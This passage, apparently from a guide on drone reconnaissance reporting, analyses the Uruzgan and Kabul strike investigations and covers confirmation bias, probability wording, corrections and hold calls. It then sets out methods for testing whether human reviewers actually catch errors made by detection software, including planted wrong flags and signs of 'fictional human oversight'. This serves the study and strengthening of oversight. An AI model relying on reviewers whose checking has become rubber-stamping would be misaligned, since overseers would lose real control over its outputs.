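Naming one watcher helps because five people at one screen may each assume that somebody else will mention a change. Bhela argues from experience and doesn't compare incidents with and without a watcher. He also doesn't discuss the risk that a watcher who knows the plan may see what it predicts. "Heading for the gap" is an inference, since the suspect may be walking to his shed. A safer report would be "He's walking west, possibly towards the gap."

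Two American investigations show how much can go wrong between seeing an image and deciding what to do. Both cases involved armed types of drone, a Predator and several Reapers. But the failures investigators reported were in interpretation and communication, and the crew of an unarmed drone could make the same mistakes.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Three Chinook helicopters took off from a firebase in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, at 02:45, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). US special forces and Afghan troops were going to search the village of Khod. Intercepted radio talk suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them, and aircraft began to follow vehicles a few kilometres away. The vehicles' passengers included shopkeepers, students, and families on their way to relatives or medical appointments. They were travelling together for safety.

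The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructed the night from the investigators' file in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The people involved had very different views of the vehicles:

| Who | Where | How they followed the vehicles | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground force commander, with a controller who spoke to aircraft for him | Khod | Radio reports and intercepted talk | Decided whether to attack |
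| Predator pilot, sensor operator and mission coordinator | Nevada | Live video | Reported to the controller by radio |
| Analysts, called screeners | Florida | Live video and a digital map | Sent text messages to the crew, but could not contact the controller |
| Special operations headquarters | Kandahar | Live video and maps | Supported and advised the commander |
| The headquarters above it | Bagram | Live video | Could press Kandahar to act |
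| Helicopter crews | On their way | Radio reports | Carried out the attack |

At 05:34 the analysts reported "a possible weapon" on a man in the back of a pickup, and the pilot passed this on at once. Two minutes later the analysts reported at least one child near an SUV. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the analysts hadn't written "possible child", and why they were quicker to report children than rifles. At 05:38 the analysts reported two children, and the pilot told the controller about a "possible rifle" and "two possible children". At 05:41, after the crew thought they saw a scuffle in the pickup, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without consulting the analysts.

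The commander asked for helicopters as a precaution, but the crews received the request as an ordinary emergency call for troops in a fight. One crew radioed that it was responding to trucks with "heavy weapons", though nobody had seen any on them.

At 06:17 the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, and the sensor operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban. Shortly before 07:00, two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west. The pilot told the controller that he couldn't tell whether they were trying to outflank the troops or leave the area. At 07:10 the lead analyst, tracking them on her map, wrote that they seemed to be leaving. When the mission coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell, she wrote that they were "too far away from blue forces [friendly troops] to be flanking", but nobody passed her view to the controller.

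During a repair stop at about 07:30, the controller asked whether the "possible children" were teenagers or toddlers. The crew told him "early teens", again without asking the analysts. The analysts then agreed and reduced the count to one adolescent.

In Kandahar, an officer who had just come on duty fetched a military lawyer. The lawyer asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. The lawyer advised that the grounds for an airstrike were insufficient, because the vehicles were moving away, he saw no hostile act or intent, and children were probably on board. The headquarters planned to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles, but the ground commander did not know this. At 08:43 he had the helicopters on the scene cleared to attack.

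According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), a helicopter fired missiles and rockets at two SUVs and a pickup. Its crew stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. The attack killed up to 23 civilians and wounded 12. The Predator did not fire, and the US Air Force (2010) confirmed that its drones had delivered no weapons.

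| | What the picture showed | What the crew reported | What the commander believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Analysts saw one child, then two | "Two possible children", later one adolescent | Only armed insurgents |
| Weapons | A few possible rifles, nothing larger | A possible rifle, and no mortar "yet" | An armed convoy |
| Movement | West, from about 5.5 kilometres away to 15 | Positions and headings, without the analysts' conclusion | A manoeuvre to surround him |

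Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He credited the ground commander with waiting for hours, but found that the crew's inaccurate reports and poor analysis at the command posts had "wasted" that time. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), the recommendations included harder training scenarios, case studies, standard terms for use under stress, and a travelling team to train command posts. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO's forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others.

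McHale also wanted the military to drop the term "military-age male", which the crew had used for the passengers, because it implies that every adult man is a fighter. McChrystal agreed. Army guidance published in 2012 warned that the word "flanking" can also lead people to assume a hostile purpose without evidence.

The Air Force's own review was less critical of the crew. It found that the pilot had acted responsibly by sending positions and letting the commander, who knew the area, interpret them. But the commander couldn't consider the analysts' conclusion because nobody had told him about it.

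Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, offers another explanation. The rules required weapons, men of fighting age and hostile movement before a strike, and he argues that the Americans looked for evidence to satisfy each condition. He finds that they never considered that the passengers might not be insurgents, though he doesn't accuse them of lying. When the crew wondered whether the vehicles were leaving, they still assumed the passengers were fighters who had called off an attack. Holder studied only one incident, so he can't say how common this is. A report form with boxes for "weapons" and "number of men" could lead an unarmed drone's crew into the same habit.

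One analyst told investigators that the Predator crew's desire to attack had affected its judgement. Even the crew of an unarmed drone can want the troops it supports to attack.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces expected another attack. In a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said that in the 36 hours before the strike, the people who would decide on it had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of them conflicting. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reapers watched a compound that intelligence linked to Islamic State.

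The driver they followed from there was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. The analysts' wording comes from investigation files that The New York Times obtained. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes those files.

| Time | What the video showed | How the Americans read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:52 | A white Corolla stops at the compound and a man hands over a bag | Contact with Islamic State | Ahmadi was collecting his employer's laptop |
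| 09:05 to 16:39 | The car picks up and drops off men, some with bags | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the car outside an office | Explosives | He was taking water home |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a walled courtyard and a man approaches | A staging point and an accomplice | He had arrived home |
| 16:53 | A missile hits the car | No civilians in the area | Ten civilians died, seven of them children |

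The analysts judged one package to be explosives because of its "careful handling and size". Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the bag at the first stop also worried them because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, thought that the intelligence was probably sound but had been wrongly connected to that house and that car. Rockets did hit the airport the next day, and reporters found that the attackers had launched them from a white Toyota.

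The people who authorised the strike knew about the threats, the suspected compound and the analysts' readings, but not that a child was in the courtyard. Said's team later found evidence of a child in the video from two minutes before launch. A CIA drone also recorded children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. One witness told investigators that new intelligence indicated the airport attack had been put off until the next day, but the team feared losing the car.

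The cameras' limited view was part of the problem. Trees and the courtyard's overhang partly obstructed it, according to the investigation file cited by Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian casualties. A report that no civilians were visible should have included this limit.

McKenzie insisted that the strike was "not a rushed strike" because the team had watched the car for eight hours, but in the same briefing he said that they had lacked time to learn the driver's pattern of life. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that Said also found the time too short for sound conclusions. Eight hours was long enough to follow Ahmadi, but not to learn that his errands were much the same on an ordinary workday.

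Said found no violation of law. He described "an aggregate process breakdown" to reporters, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, a public summary of the classified findings, recommends procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how teams check for civilians. Said also told reporters that a "red team" working beside the strike team to question its conclusions might help prevent such mistakes.

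### When every sign points the same way

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. In both cases, the viewers treated ordinary behaviour as a sign of attack. Devout Muslims pray at dawn whether or not they are fighters, and men with bags get out of shared cars in every city. Like the tracks at abandoned houses, these signs are weak evidence because they are common among innocent people.

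The Uruzgan crew also took the absence of visible weapons as a sign that the passengers had hidden them, so the passengers looked guilty with or without a rifle. When the crew saw no rifles on the men in the pickup, the pilot said that such men hid weapons under their clothes. Later the crew supposed that the passengers had left their weapons in the vehicles.

Investigators asked the controller what the convoy could have done to avoid the attack, and he replied that it could have "travelled north". The analysts in Florida had concluded that the vehicles were leaving, which should have had much the same effect as a turn to the north, but the controller never heard this. A team can ask the same question before it acts, and if nobody can name an innocent action that would change their minds, they are no longer testing their belief.

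### Doubt and corrections

The pilot's 05:38 message in Uruzgan called both the rifle and the children "possible", although the analysts had expressed uncertainty only about the rifle. The word is too vague to help a commander, since it can mean any probability from 1% to 99%. American intelligence agencies use a scale for written analysis in which "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80%, and "very likely" 80 to 95%. The scale works only if everyone on the radio has learned it.

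Likelihood also differs from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. A person can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst who watched a man for four seconds through haze may also put the chance that he is armed at 50%, but with low confidence. The commander needs both, because low confidence is a reason to look again.

Corrections often fail to replace the first report because people have already acted on it or repeated it. Within 20 minutes of the Kabul strike, members of the strike team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Two to three hours after the strike, a frame-by-frame review had found that three children were dead. According to Khan, Central Command said later that day that it had "no indications" of civilian deaths, then issued an update that mentioned the possibility but left out the analysts' finding.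 Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous". McKenzie acknowledged the mistake on 17 September.

A correction can also be entered in the wrong system. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The imagery in this case came from satellites. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that images showed walls and new entrances separating the school from a neighbouring military base by about 2017. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but the system they used didn't connect to the main targeting database, so the site kept its military label. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff had relied on images about seven years old.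 These accounts come from unnamed officials and press investigations. The Pentagon had not released its own report by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

A drone unit can number its reports so that a correction can refer to the one it replaces. The unit should send the old and new wording to everyone who received the original and have each of them read the correction back. Whoever keeps the shared map should change the label immediately and leave the old one visible but crossed out.

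The correction should also include the reason for the change. When the Uruzgan analysts changed their report from two possible children to one adolescent, the controller couldn't tell whether they had misjudged the other child or lost sight of him.

### Who can stop the process

In Uruzgan, the headquarters in Kandahar had a safer plan but no quick way to tell the ground commander. An officer there assumed the commander had switched off his satellite radio to save its batteries. Headquarters would have had to text the Predator crew in Nevada, the crew would have had to radio the controller, and the commander would then have had to turn on a satellite phone. The commander testified that he told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to let the helicopters attack, but investigators found no record of his message. The officer on duty said he would have stopped the attack if he had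 known.

The lawyer could only advise. The analysts could object, but they didn't know the pilot hadn't passed on their objection, and the first explosion astonished them.

A unit could let anyone watching the video call "hold". Everyone on the network would repeat the word, and nobody would attack based on the imagery until the commander had heard the objection from the person who raised it. The commander could overrule the objection, because troops under fire may be unable to wait, but would have to give a reason, which somebody would record. The rule also depends on two-way communication, so before take-off the crew should test the link back to the commander and know who is acting on its reports.

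### Does a dissenter help when minutes count?

An urgent decision can still leave time for a red team. In Uruzgan, 93 minutes passed between the lead analyst's message that the vehicles were leaving and the clearance to attack. But the lead analyst already disagreed, with good reason, so giving her a direct line to the controller would have been more useful than appointing an official sceptic.

A dissenter is most useful early, while the team still has time to check facts. In Kabul, the car was in the courtyard for only two minutes before the strike, which left no time for debate. But it had stood outside the aid group's office for an hour and 47 minutes that afternoon. A dissenter could have asked then who worked in the building, and the correct answer might have changed how the analysts interpreted everything the men loaded there.

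The team needs to agree in advance on conditions for the last minutes. For example, it could decide that a figure much shorter than the car's roof means an automatic hold. Somebody then has to watch the edges of the courtyard for such a figure while everyone else watches the car.

Teammates can discount an objection if they know that someone was assigned to make it. In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues found that people who really disagreed prompted better thinking in a group than people who were playing the part. A leader can reduce this problem by first asking everyone, starting with the most junior, for a private doubt. The assigned dissenter can then offer a rival explanation that the team can check, such as "If these are families, women will probably get out at the next stop."

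Dissent can also lead to deaths if the threat is real. A team that doubted the threat and let a car bomb through three days after the airport attack would have been criticized for it. The dissenter should suggest other explanations and propose a quick check, while the commander remains responsible for deciding whether there is time for it.

Said limited his recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities. The Uruzgan strike suggests that they should apply more widely, since the commander there had hours to decide, in open country, and still received only one version of events.

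After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon expanded its staff for preventing civilian harm, adding people who could object to a planned strike. The Los Angeles Times reports that the current administration has since cut these teams by about 90%, and that Central Command's went from ten people to one. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A review might not have caught the mistake, but it would have given someone a chance to ask why a military compound had a football pitch.

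### Should the commander watch the video?

Bhela thinks anyone whose decisions depend on the drone's picture should be able to see it, but he doesn't want the commander to watch it continuously. He once saw an incident commander stare at a feed for three minutes, during which the suspect didn't move and a gap in the perimeter went unfilled.

Senior officers in the Uruzgan case had the video, which helped some of them and misled others. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the headquarters in Bagram, walked into his operations centre and asked, "Have we dropped?" He then watched the feed, concluded that the vehicles were approaching the troops, and telephoned Kandahar at 08:20 to urge an attack. He hadn't looked at a map. When an investigator later showed him an icon on the video that gave the direction of travel, Benton admitted he had missed it.

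The staff in Kandahar watched the same feed and saw that the vehicles were moving away. They had the route on a digital map, and their lawyer asked for a distance before giving an opinion. The video helped when people combined it with other information and had someone to question their reading of it.

Having the drone feed on a screen in the room was not enough either. For most of the night, an inexperienced captain in Kandahar followed the feed and acknowledged reports while his senior officers slept. McHale called this "a pretty passive kind of watching". Someone assigned to watch the feed, with clear duties, might have raised the alarm sooner.

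A commander's own interpretation of the imagery also carries too much weight. After Benton's call, the officer in charge at Kandahar was reluctant to let the vehicles continue, although his lawyer advised against a strike and another officer wanted to keep watching. If a commander says "That's a weapon" first, an analyst who disagrees has to contradict a superior.

Poor viewing conditions can also make an unaided look misleading. Airwars describes a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in which viewers thought a person was dragging "an unknown heavy object". A later review on a 62-inch high-definition screen found the object was probably a smaller person. The strike had killed a child. A commander who glances at a tablet in daylight may see less than the analyst but feel just as sure.

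The video should go to the command post, where the watcher can use it and the commander can ask to see a particular moment. The analyst should describe that moment before the commander looks at the frame, and should stay on the line while the commander looks. If no second person can interpret the imagery, a time-stamped still with a written description is safer than a stream that the commander has to interpret alone.

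### A model report

The tracks Oleksiy saw by the well can serve as an example. The details below are invented, and the percentages are based on the previous section's invented counts of tracks and cut wood at abandoned houses.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Report | No. 14, 09:20. Replaces nothing. |
| Source | One drone, daylight camera, clear picture. Only the pilot has seen the live video. Two stills attached. |
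| Observation | At 09:12, a line of fresh marks ran from the trees to the well and on towards the house. They were not there at 15:40 yesterday. |
| Not seen | No people or vehicles. A shed hid half of the yard, and nobody could see inside the house. |
| Inference | Something walked to the well overnight. It may have been an animal, a returning owner or a soldier. |
| Likelihood | Soldiers in the house: unlikely, about 23%. |
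| Confidence | Low. The marks are too small in the picture to tell a hoof from a boot. |
| What would raise it | Cut wood in the hidden part of the yard: about 64%. |
| What would lower it | A clear view of the yard with no cut wood: about 12%. |
| Another view | The second analyst thinks that the spacing suits a dog, and has not seen a closer picture. |
| Next step | Film the yard from the north by 10:00. Until then, this report does not support an attack on the house. |

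The 12% comes from the same counts as the other figures. Of the 35 houses with tracks, about 27.5 would have no cut wood (3.2 occupied and 24.3 empty), and 3.2 ÷ 27.5 is about 12%.

Nobody can read a table like this over a busy radio, so the sender should also write the version that people will repeat: "Fresh tracks at the well, maybe an animal. Nobody seen. Soldiers unlikely. Hold on the house until we've filmed the yard." All but one of these sentences convey doubt, so shortening the message is less likely to remove it.

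## Testing operators and the oversight they provide

In Report No. 14, an analyst put the chance of soldiers being in the house at 23%. A commander can rely on that figure only if somebody has compared the analyst's earlier judgements with what turned out to be true. The person who reviews the software's flags needs the same check. Adding a reviewer takes time and money, and it improves oversight only if the reviewer catches errors that would otherwise get through.

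### Measuring workload and awareness

The usual questionnaire for workload is NASA's Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, the operator rates its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. The operator then looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of these scales and picks the one that mattered more. Suppose someone rates mental demand at 80 out of 100 and picks it five times, time pressure at 70 (four times), effort at 60 (three), frustration at 50 (two), performance at 40 (once) and physical demand at 10 (never):

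(80 × 5 + 70 × 4 + 60 × 3 + 50 × 2 + 40 × 1 + 10 × 0) ÷ 15 = 67

Operators rate their workload from memory, so the rating for an eight-hour shift can fail to reflect a two-minute crisis. Someone who has stopped checking flags will also report an easy day, and can't be told apart from an efficient colleague by the score alone.

A trainer can test situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The trainer stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers, such as how many people are in the courtyard, which way the white van left, or whether the drone will have to turn back within ten minutes. *FleetScape* paused its runs in much the same way. SAGAT measures only the knowledge the trainer thought to ask about, and operators who expect the questions may start memorising details. Nobody can pause a real mission,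 but a supervisor can ask an operator one such question over the intercom.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks operators to rate themselves on ten items. These cover how well they understood the situation, how much attention they had available (supply), and how much attention the situation required (demand). The score is understanding plus supply minus demand. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a 1998 comparison in which SAGAT reflected what people knew, while SART was closer to how confident they felt. They also cite a study of control-room operators in which the supply and demand ratings overlapped with NASA-TLX. If SART and NASA-TLX scores both improve, they may therefore reflect the same change.

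Reaction time runs from the moment a target appears to the moment the operator reports it. On a live feed, the tester has to subtract the video delay. The average leaves out every target the operator never noticed, so someone who takes four seconds and finds six vehicles in ten looks better than someone who takes seven seconds and finds nine. A measure such as the share of targets found within ten seconds includes the misses. People can also get faster without becoming more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people a new display for checking the work of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

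### Two small experiments from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested whether vibrations help supervisors of self-driving vehicles notice hazards. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England, aged 24 to 35, took part. In the drone version, each participant's aircraft hovered among 14 others, and up to three of those flew at it from about 50 metres away, arriving in a little over three seconds. Participants monitored the hazards on four camera views, through a vest with the screens off, or with both. The vest buzzed at a point matching each hazard's direction and height. Each person also did a version with a self-driving car, and repeated every combination three times.

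In the drone version, the average SART score was 16.0 with the screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. Workload was similar, at 5.4 with the screens alone, 5.5 with the vest alone and 5.8 with both, but with 18 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

People who could see nothing therefore rated their awareness higher than people watching four cameras. Of the 5.5 points they gained, about 3.3 came from rating the situation as less demanding and 2.0 from feeling that they understood it better. They may have known more about where the hazards were, since a buzz on the left shoulder is hard to miss, or the task may only have felt simpler with nothing to look at. The participants also reported how many aircraft had approached, from where and in what order, and the researchers recorded when each person was ready to answer. Wang and colleagues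 give no results for accuracy or response time, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

A vest that signals by touch could usefully warn a reconnaissance crew that the video has frozen, because their eyes are already busy, but it can't convey visual details such as whether a man is holding a shovel.

In the drone triage study by Saha and colleagues, seven participants, all experienced with games that require fast typing, rated their workload with and without an AI assistant on three of the six NASA-TLX scales, from 1 to 5. With the assistant, average mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43, effort from 2.43 to 1.43 and frustration from 2.86 to 1.86. The ratings without the assistant were all below the middle of the scale, so the task was probably too easy to show how the assistant would help an overloaded operator. Saha and colleagues don't report whether they varied the order of the two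 versions. If everyone started without the assistant, practice alone could have lowered the later ratings. The researchers didn't measure how many casualties people found, and they advise caution because of the small sample.

### Finding more targets but judging worse

A test of accuracy has to measure both the hit rate, which is the share of real targets that the analyst reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other scenes that the analyst wrongly reports as targets. The hit rate is not enough by itself because an analyst who reports every scene as a target has a perfect hit rate.

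Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each scene gives the analyst an impression of how much it looks like a target. Scenes with targets tend to give stronger impressions, but the two groups overlap, and the analyst reports every scene above some personal threshold. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups, so it shows how well the analyst can tell targets from everything else, wherever the threshold is:

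d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%.

Suppose an analyst working alone finds 80% of targets with 10% false alarms. With detection software, the same analyst finds 90% with 30% false alarms.

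- Alone: 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12
- With software: 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.80

With the software, the analyst finds more targets because they are more willing to report one, but they are worse at telling targets from empty scenes. The formula predicts that an analyst working alone, with a threshold low enough to report targets in 30% of empty scenes, would find about 95% of the targets. Telling the analyst to report anything doubtful would therefore have worked better than the software.

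The extra false alarms matter most when targets are rare. Among 1,000 objects that include 10 military vehicles, the analyst alone makes 8 correct reports and 99 false ones. With the software, the analyst makes 9 correct reports and 297 false ones, which is 198 more false reports for one more vehicle found.

The formula assumes that impressions vary equally for targets and other scenes, and it fails if someone scores exactly 0% or 100%. Continuous video has no natural count of scenes without a target, so the tester has to cut it into clips of equal length. Small tests give unreliable values. To show that a fall from 2.12 to 1.80 was more than chance, a tester would need at least 370 clips with a target and 370 without, in each condition.

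### Comparing the person, the software and the pair

A unit can find out whether the person adds anything by giving the same set of clips to analysts without the software, to the software alone, and to analysts using the software. Nobody should see the same clip twice, and half of the analysts should start with the software so that practice doesn't favour either condition. In this invented example, the software alone finds 91% of targets with 33% false alarms:

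| Who decides | Targets found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Software alone | 91% | 33% | 1.8 |
| Analyst using the software | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Analyst and software judge separately, and report only what both mark | 73% | 3% | 2.4 |

The analyst using the software gets almost the same results as the software alone. These results are consistent with the analyst rejecting 3 of every 33 false flags and 1 of every 91 correct ones. If the trial had compared only the first and third rows, the manager would have seen a gain in targets found, but not that the analyst's review had almost no effect.

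The last row is a calculation that assumes the analyst's and the software's mistakes are unrelated. It shows how much an independent second opinion helps, although reporting only what both have marked would miss more than a quarter of the targets. In practice, people and software often misjudge the same shapes, so the benefit would be smaller.

Research in other fields suggests that a person working with an AI can do no better than the person alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a model's risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the score. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

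The US Army's trial of its target-recognition software, reported by ExecutiveGov, drew on soldiers' comments, which aren't enough to answer this question. The flight test planned at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona would be a good time for the full comparison, because testers on a range can place the vehicles and decoys themselves and so know the right answer for every scene.

### Planting wrong flags

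A more direct way to test oversight is to plant wrong software flags among real ones and count how many the reviewer rejects. Suppose a reviewer catches 6 of 20, or 30%. With so few flags, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's true catch rate runs from about 15% to 52%, so a reviewer who catches half of all errors and one who catches a sixth could both plausibly get this result. If the reviewer caught 60 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%.

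The tester should also count how many correct flags the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything will catch all 20 planted errors. To test whether the reviewer notices objects the software missed, the tester can remove the box from a vehicle that the software found and see whether the reviewer reports the vehicle unprompted.

Errors planted to test operators have to resemble the software's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on software security, offers a way to check this by comparing how often a checker misses the machine's own faults with how often the checker misses faults from elsewhere. If a reviewer misses 60% of the errors the software makes but only 30% of errors that a colleague invented, the ratio is 2, and the reviewer tends to fail where the software fails. A test made only of invented errors would overrate that reviewer.

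Planted errors also have to be rare. People grow suspicious when half the flags are wrong, as they were in the experiment with West Point cadets. If a unit reviews 244 flags a day, as in the earlier example, and plants one error in every hundred, it takes about 82 days to collect 200 planted errors. Pooling reviewers shortens that time, but then the result describes the whole crew. A unit that plants errors in real work also needs a safeguard to keep planted labels off the shared map if a reviewer approves them. A unit without one should use recorded video.

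Testing may also keep reviewers alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which experts who had become complacent with a reliable machine grew watchful again when its accuracy varied more. Commanders should use the results to decide on training and shift lengths. If they use them to punish reviewers, the reviewers will learn to protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful.

### From student volunteers to tired crews

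The Cranfield participants sat in a laboratory for up to two hours, with regular breaks, and a hazard appeared about ten seconds into every trial, after a warning sound. An analyst at four in the morning may have watched an empty road for six hours, and gets no warning before something important happens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to slower work, longer sessions or real settings. Other studies have similar limits. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of how people oversee AI mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and researchers are only beginning to study how people do it in real work.

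Results from student volunteers carry over best to military crews when they concern what people can make out on a screen. If volunteers can't tell a rifle from a shovel in a blurred frame, a tired sergeant probably can't either. Error rates carry over least well. Training and a stake in the result lower a military crew's error rate, but night shifts, radio traffic and a waiting commander raise it, so a unit can't simply add a margin to a laboratory figure.

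It can, however, test its own people under their own conditions, for example by giving analysts comparable sets of recorded clips in the first and last hours of a shift, by day and by night, and comparing d′. A fall in d′ means they are worse at telling targets from everything else. If d′ holds steady while hits and false alarms both drop, they have become less willing to report, and a reminder may help more than a rest.

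A single test soon after new software arrives can also mislead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later returned to their old habits. Analysts might instead start out wary and grow more trusting. The unit should repeat the comparison after several months.

### Qualification checks

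The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-4—Aircrew Evaluation Criteria* (2024) describes how examiners test crews of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. Sensor operators take open-book and closed-book exams, and an examiner then watches them work on a mission. The examiner grades each area of performance as qualified, marginal or unqualified. These areas include whether the operator collected every target with the best coverage and handed over properly to the next crew. Situation awareness is a critical area, so an unqualified grade there fails the operator on the whole check. The examiner judges it from behaviour, such as whether the operator noticed unexpected events, spoke up and acted correctly. No area requires a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

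Under U.S. Air Force (2022), a pass lasts until the end of the 17th month after the month of the check. Someone who fails works under supervision and must pass again by the end of the third month, preferably with a different examiner. To see how people perform on an ordinary day, squadrons also run no-notice checks, which crew members learn about only after they begin preparing for the mission. Examiners may not test their own superiors, and commanders can have one examiner check whether another grades objectively.

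Analysts face less formal testing. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS) Training, Certification, and Quality Management* (2020) replaced the older evaluation programme for the American analysis network with a quality management system. Imagery analysts now qualify by completing their courses and a list of training tasks. Two people review every product before release, and each group re-examines at least 5% of its reports every month.

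Commanders can also order assessments of people in particular roles. The assessor always tests how they manage resources and adds at least one other topic, such as choosing the right checklist or responding to a provocation. The list of topics doesn't include interpreting video correctly.

Reviewing reports is useful because it examines the work that commanders actually receive. But if a group writes 200 reports a month and ten contain a serious misreading, a 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing reports also cannot reveal omissions, such as a man in a courtyard whom nobody reported.

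A unit can add clips with known answers to each periodic check and have operators review some with the software and some without. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided, and scheduling practice without the machine so that they keep the skill. The clips have to match the job. Under the old American system that Hollock described, analysts who watched only video had to requalify on still images. Sixty clips are too few to rank people, but a very low score is reason enough for more training.

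### Exercises with jamming and unclear scenes

The U.S. Air Force has added "contested, degraded, and operationally limited operations", which covers conditions such as jamming, to its evaluation manual for crews of the armed MQ-9. A small unit can practise for jamming without a transmitter by using replay software to freeze the picture while the clock keeps running, delay the video by ten seconds, or shift the reported position by 300 metres. The trainer then records how long the crew takes to notice, which reports it sent in the meantime, and whether it corrected them afterwards. A crew that notices a frozen picture after a minute but leaves "yard empty" on the map has passed the detection part of the test but not the correction part.

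To test operators on unclear scenes, the trainer needs clips whose true content is known. Actors can carry shovels, tripods and rifles across a field while a drone films them from several distances. Some clips should be too poor for anyone to judge, and "can't tell" should earn full marks on those, so that operators don't learn to guess.

Trainers can use the same clips to measure confirmation bias. They tell one group of crews to expect an attack and tell another that it is market day, then show both groups the same footage of men with shovels. If the first group reports weapons in 60% of the clips and the second in 25%, the briefing accounts for much of the difference. Commanders could then see how strongly their briefings affect the reports they receive.

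The crew should also practise stopping. In Uruzgan, the analysts concluded that the vehicles were leaving, but their conclusion never reached the commander. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests timing how long a halt takes in exercises. In a drone unit, the most junior analyst could call "hold" whenever they choose, and the trainer could time how long the call takes to reach the commander.

Air & Space Forces Magazine described a week-long evaluation that the American analysis network held twice a year during real operations, partly to find out which tactics worked. Observers of a live operation see the fatigue and noise that a simulator lacks. But they usually don't know what was actually in the house under surveillance, so a unit also needs staged exercises.

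### Reviewing real missions

After a mission, the Glass Box checks can establish whether the drone flew where it should have. Assessing the oversight itself requires a record of the images as the analyst saw them, the software's label and score, the analyst's first reading and final decision with their times, and any action taken as a result. A second analyst who hasn't read the first report should relabel a sample of the images.

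The sample should include video that nobody flagged. Suppose a unit has 5,000 unflagged clips and finds two overlooked vehicles in a random 200. Its best estimate is 50 overlooked vehicles, but the true number could be between about 14 and 180. The unit could not get even this rough estimate by reviewing approved flags, however many it checked.

A unit can test the probability words in its reports against what soldiers find when they later visit the places described. If analysts called 40 sightings "likely", which should mean 55 to 80%, and soldiers confirmed only 18 (45%), the analysts were overconfident. Because soldiers mostly visit places already labelled suspicious, the unit should also check some of the houses its analysts dismissed, where it is safe.

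The records can also show when approval has become routine. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", an arrangement that keeps the appearance of control while weakening it in practice. Each warning sign can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign in the records | How to check it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
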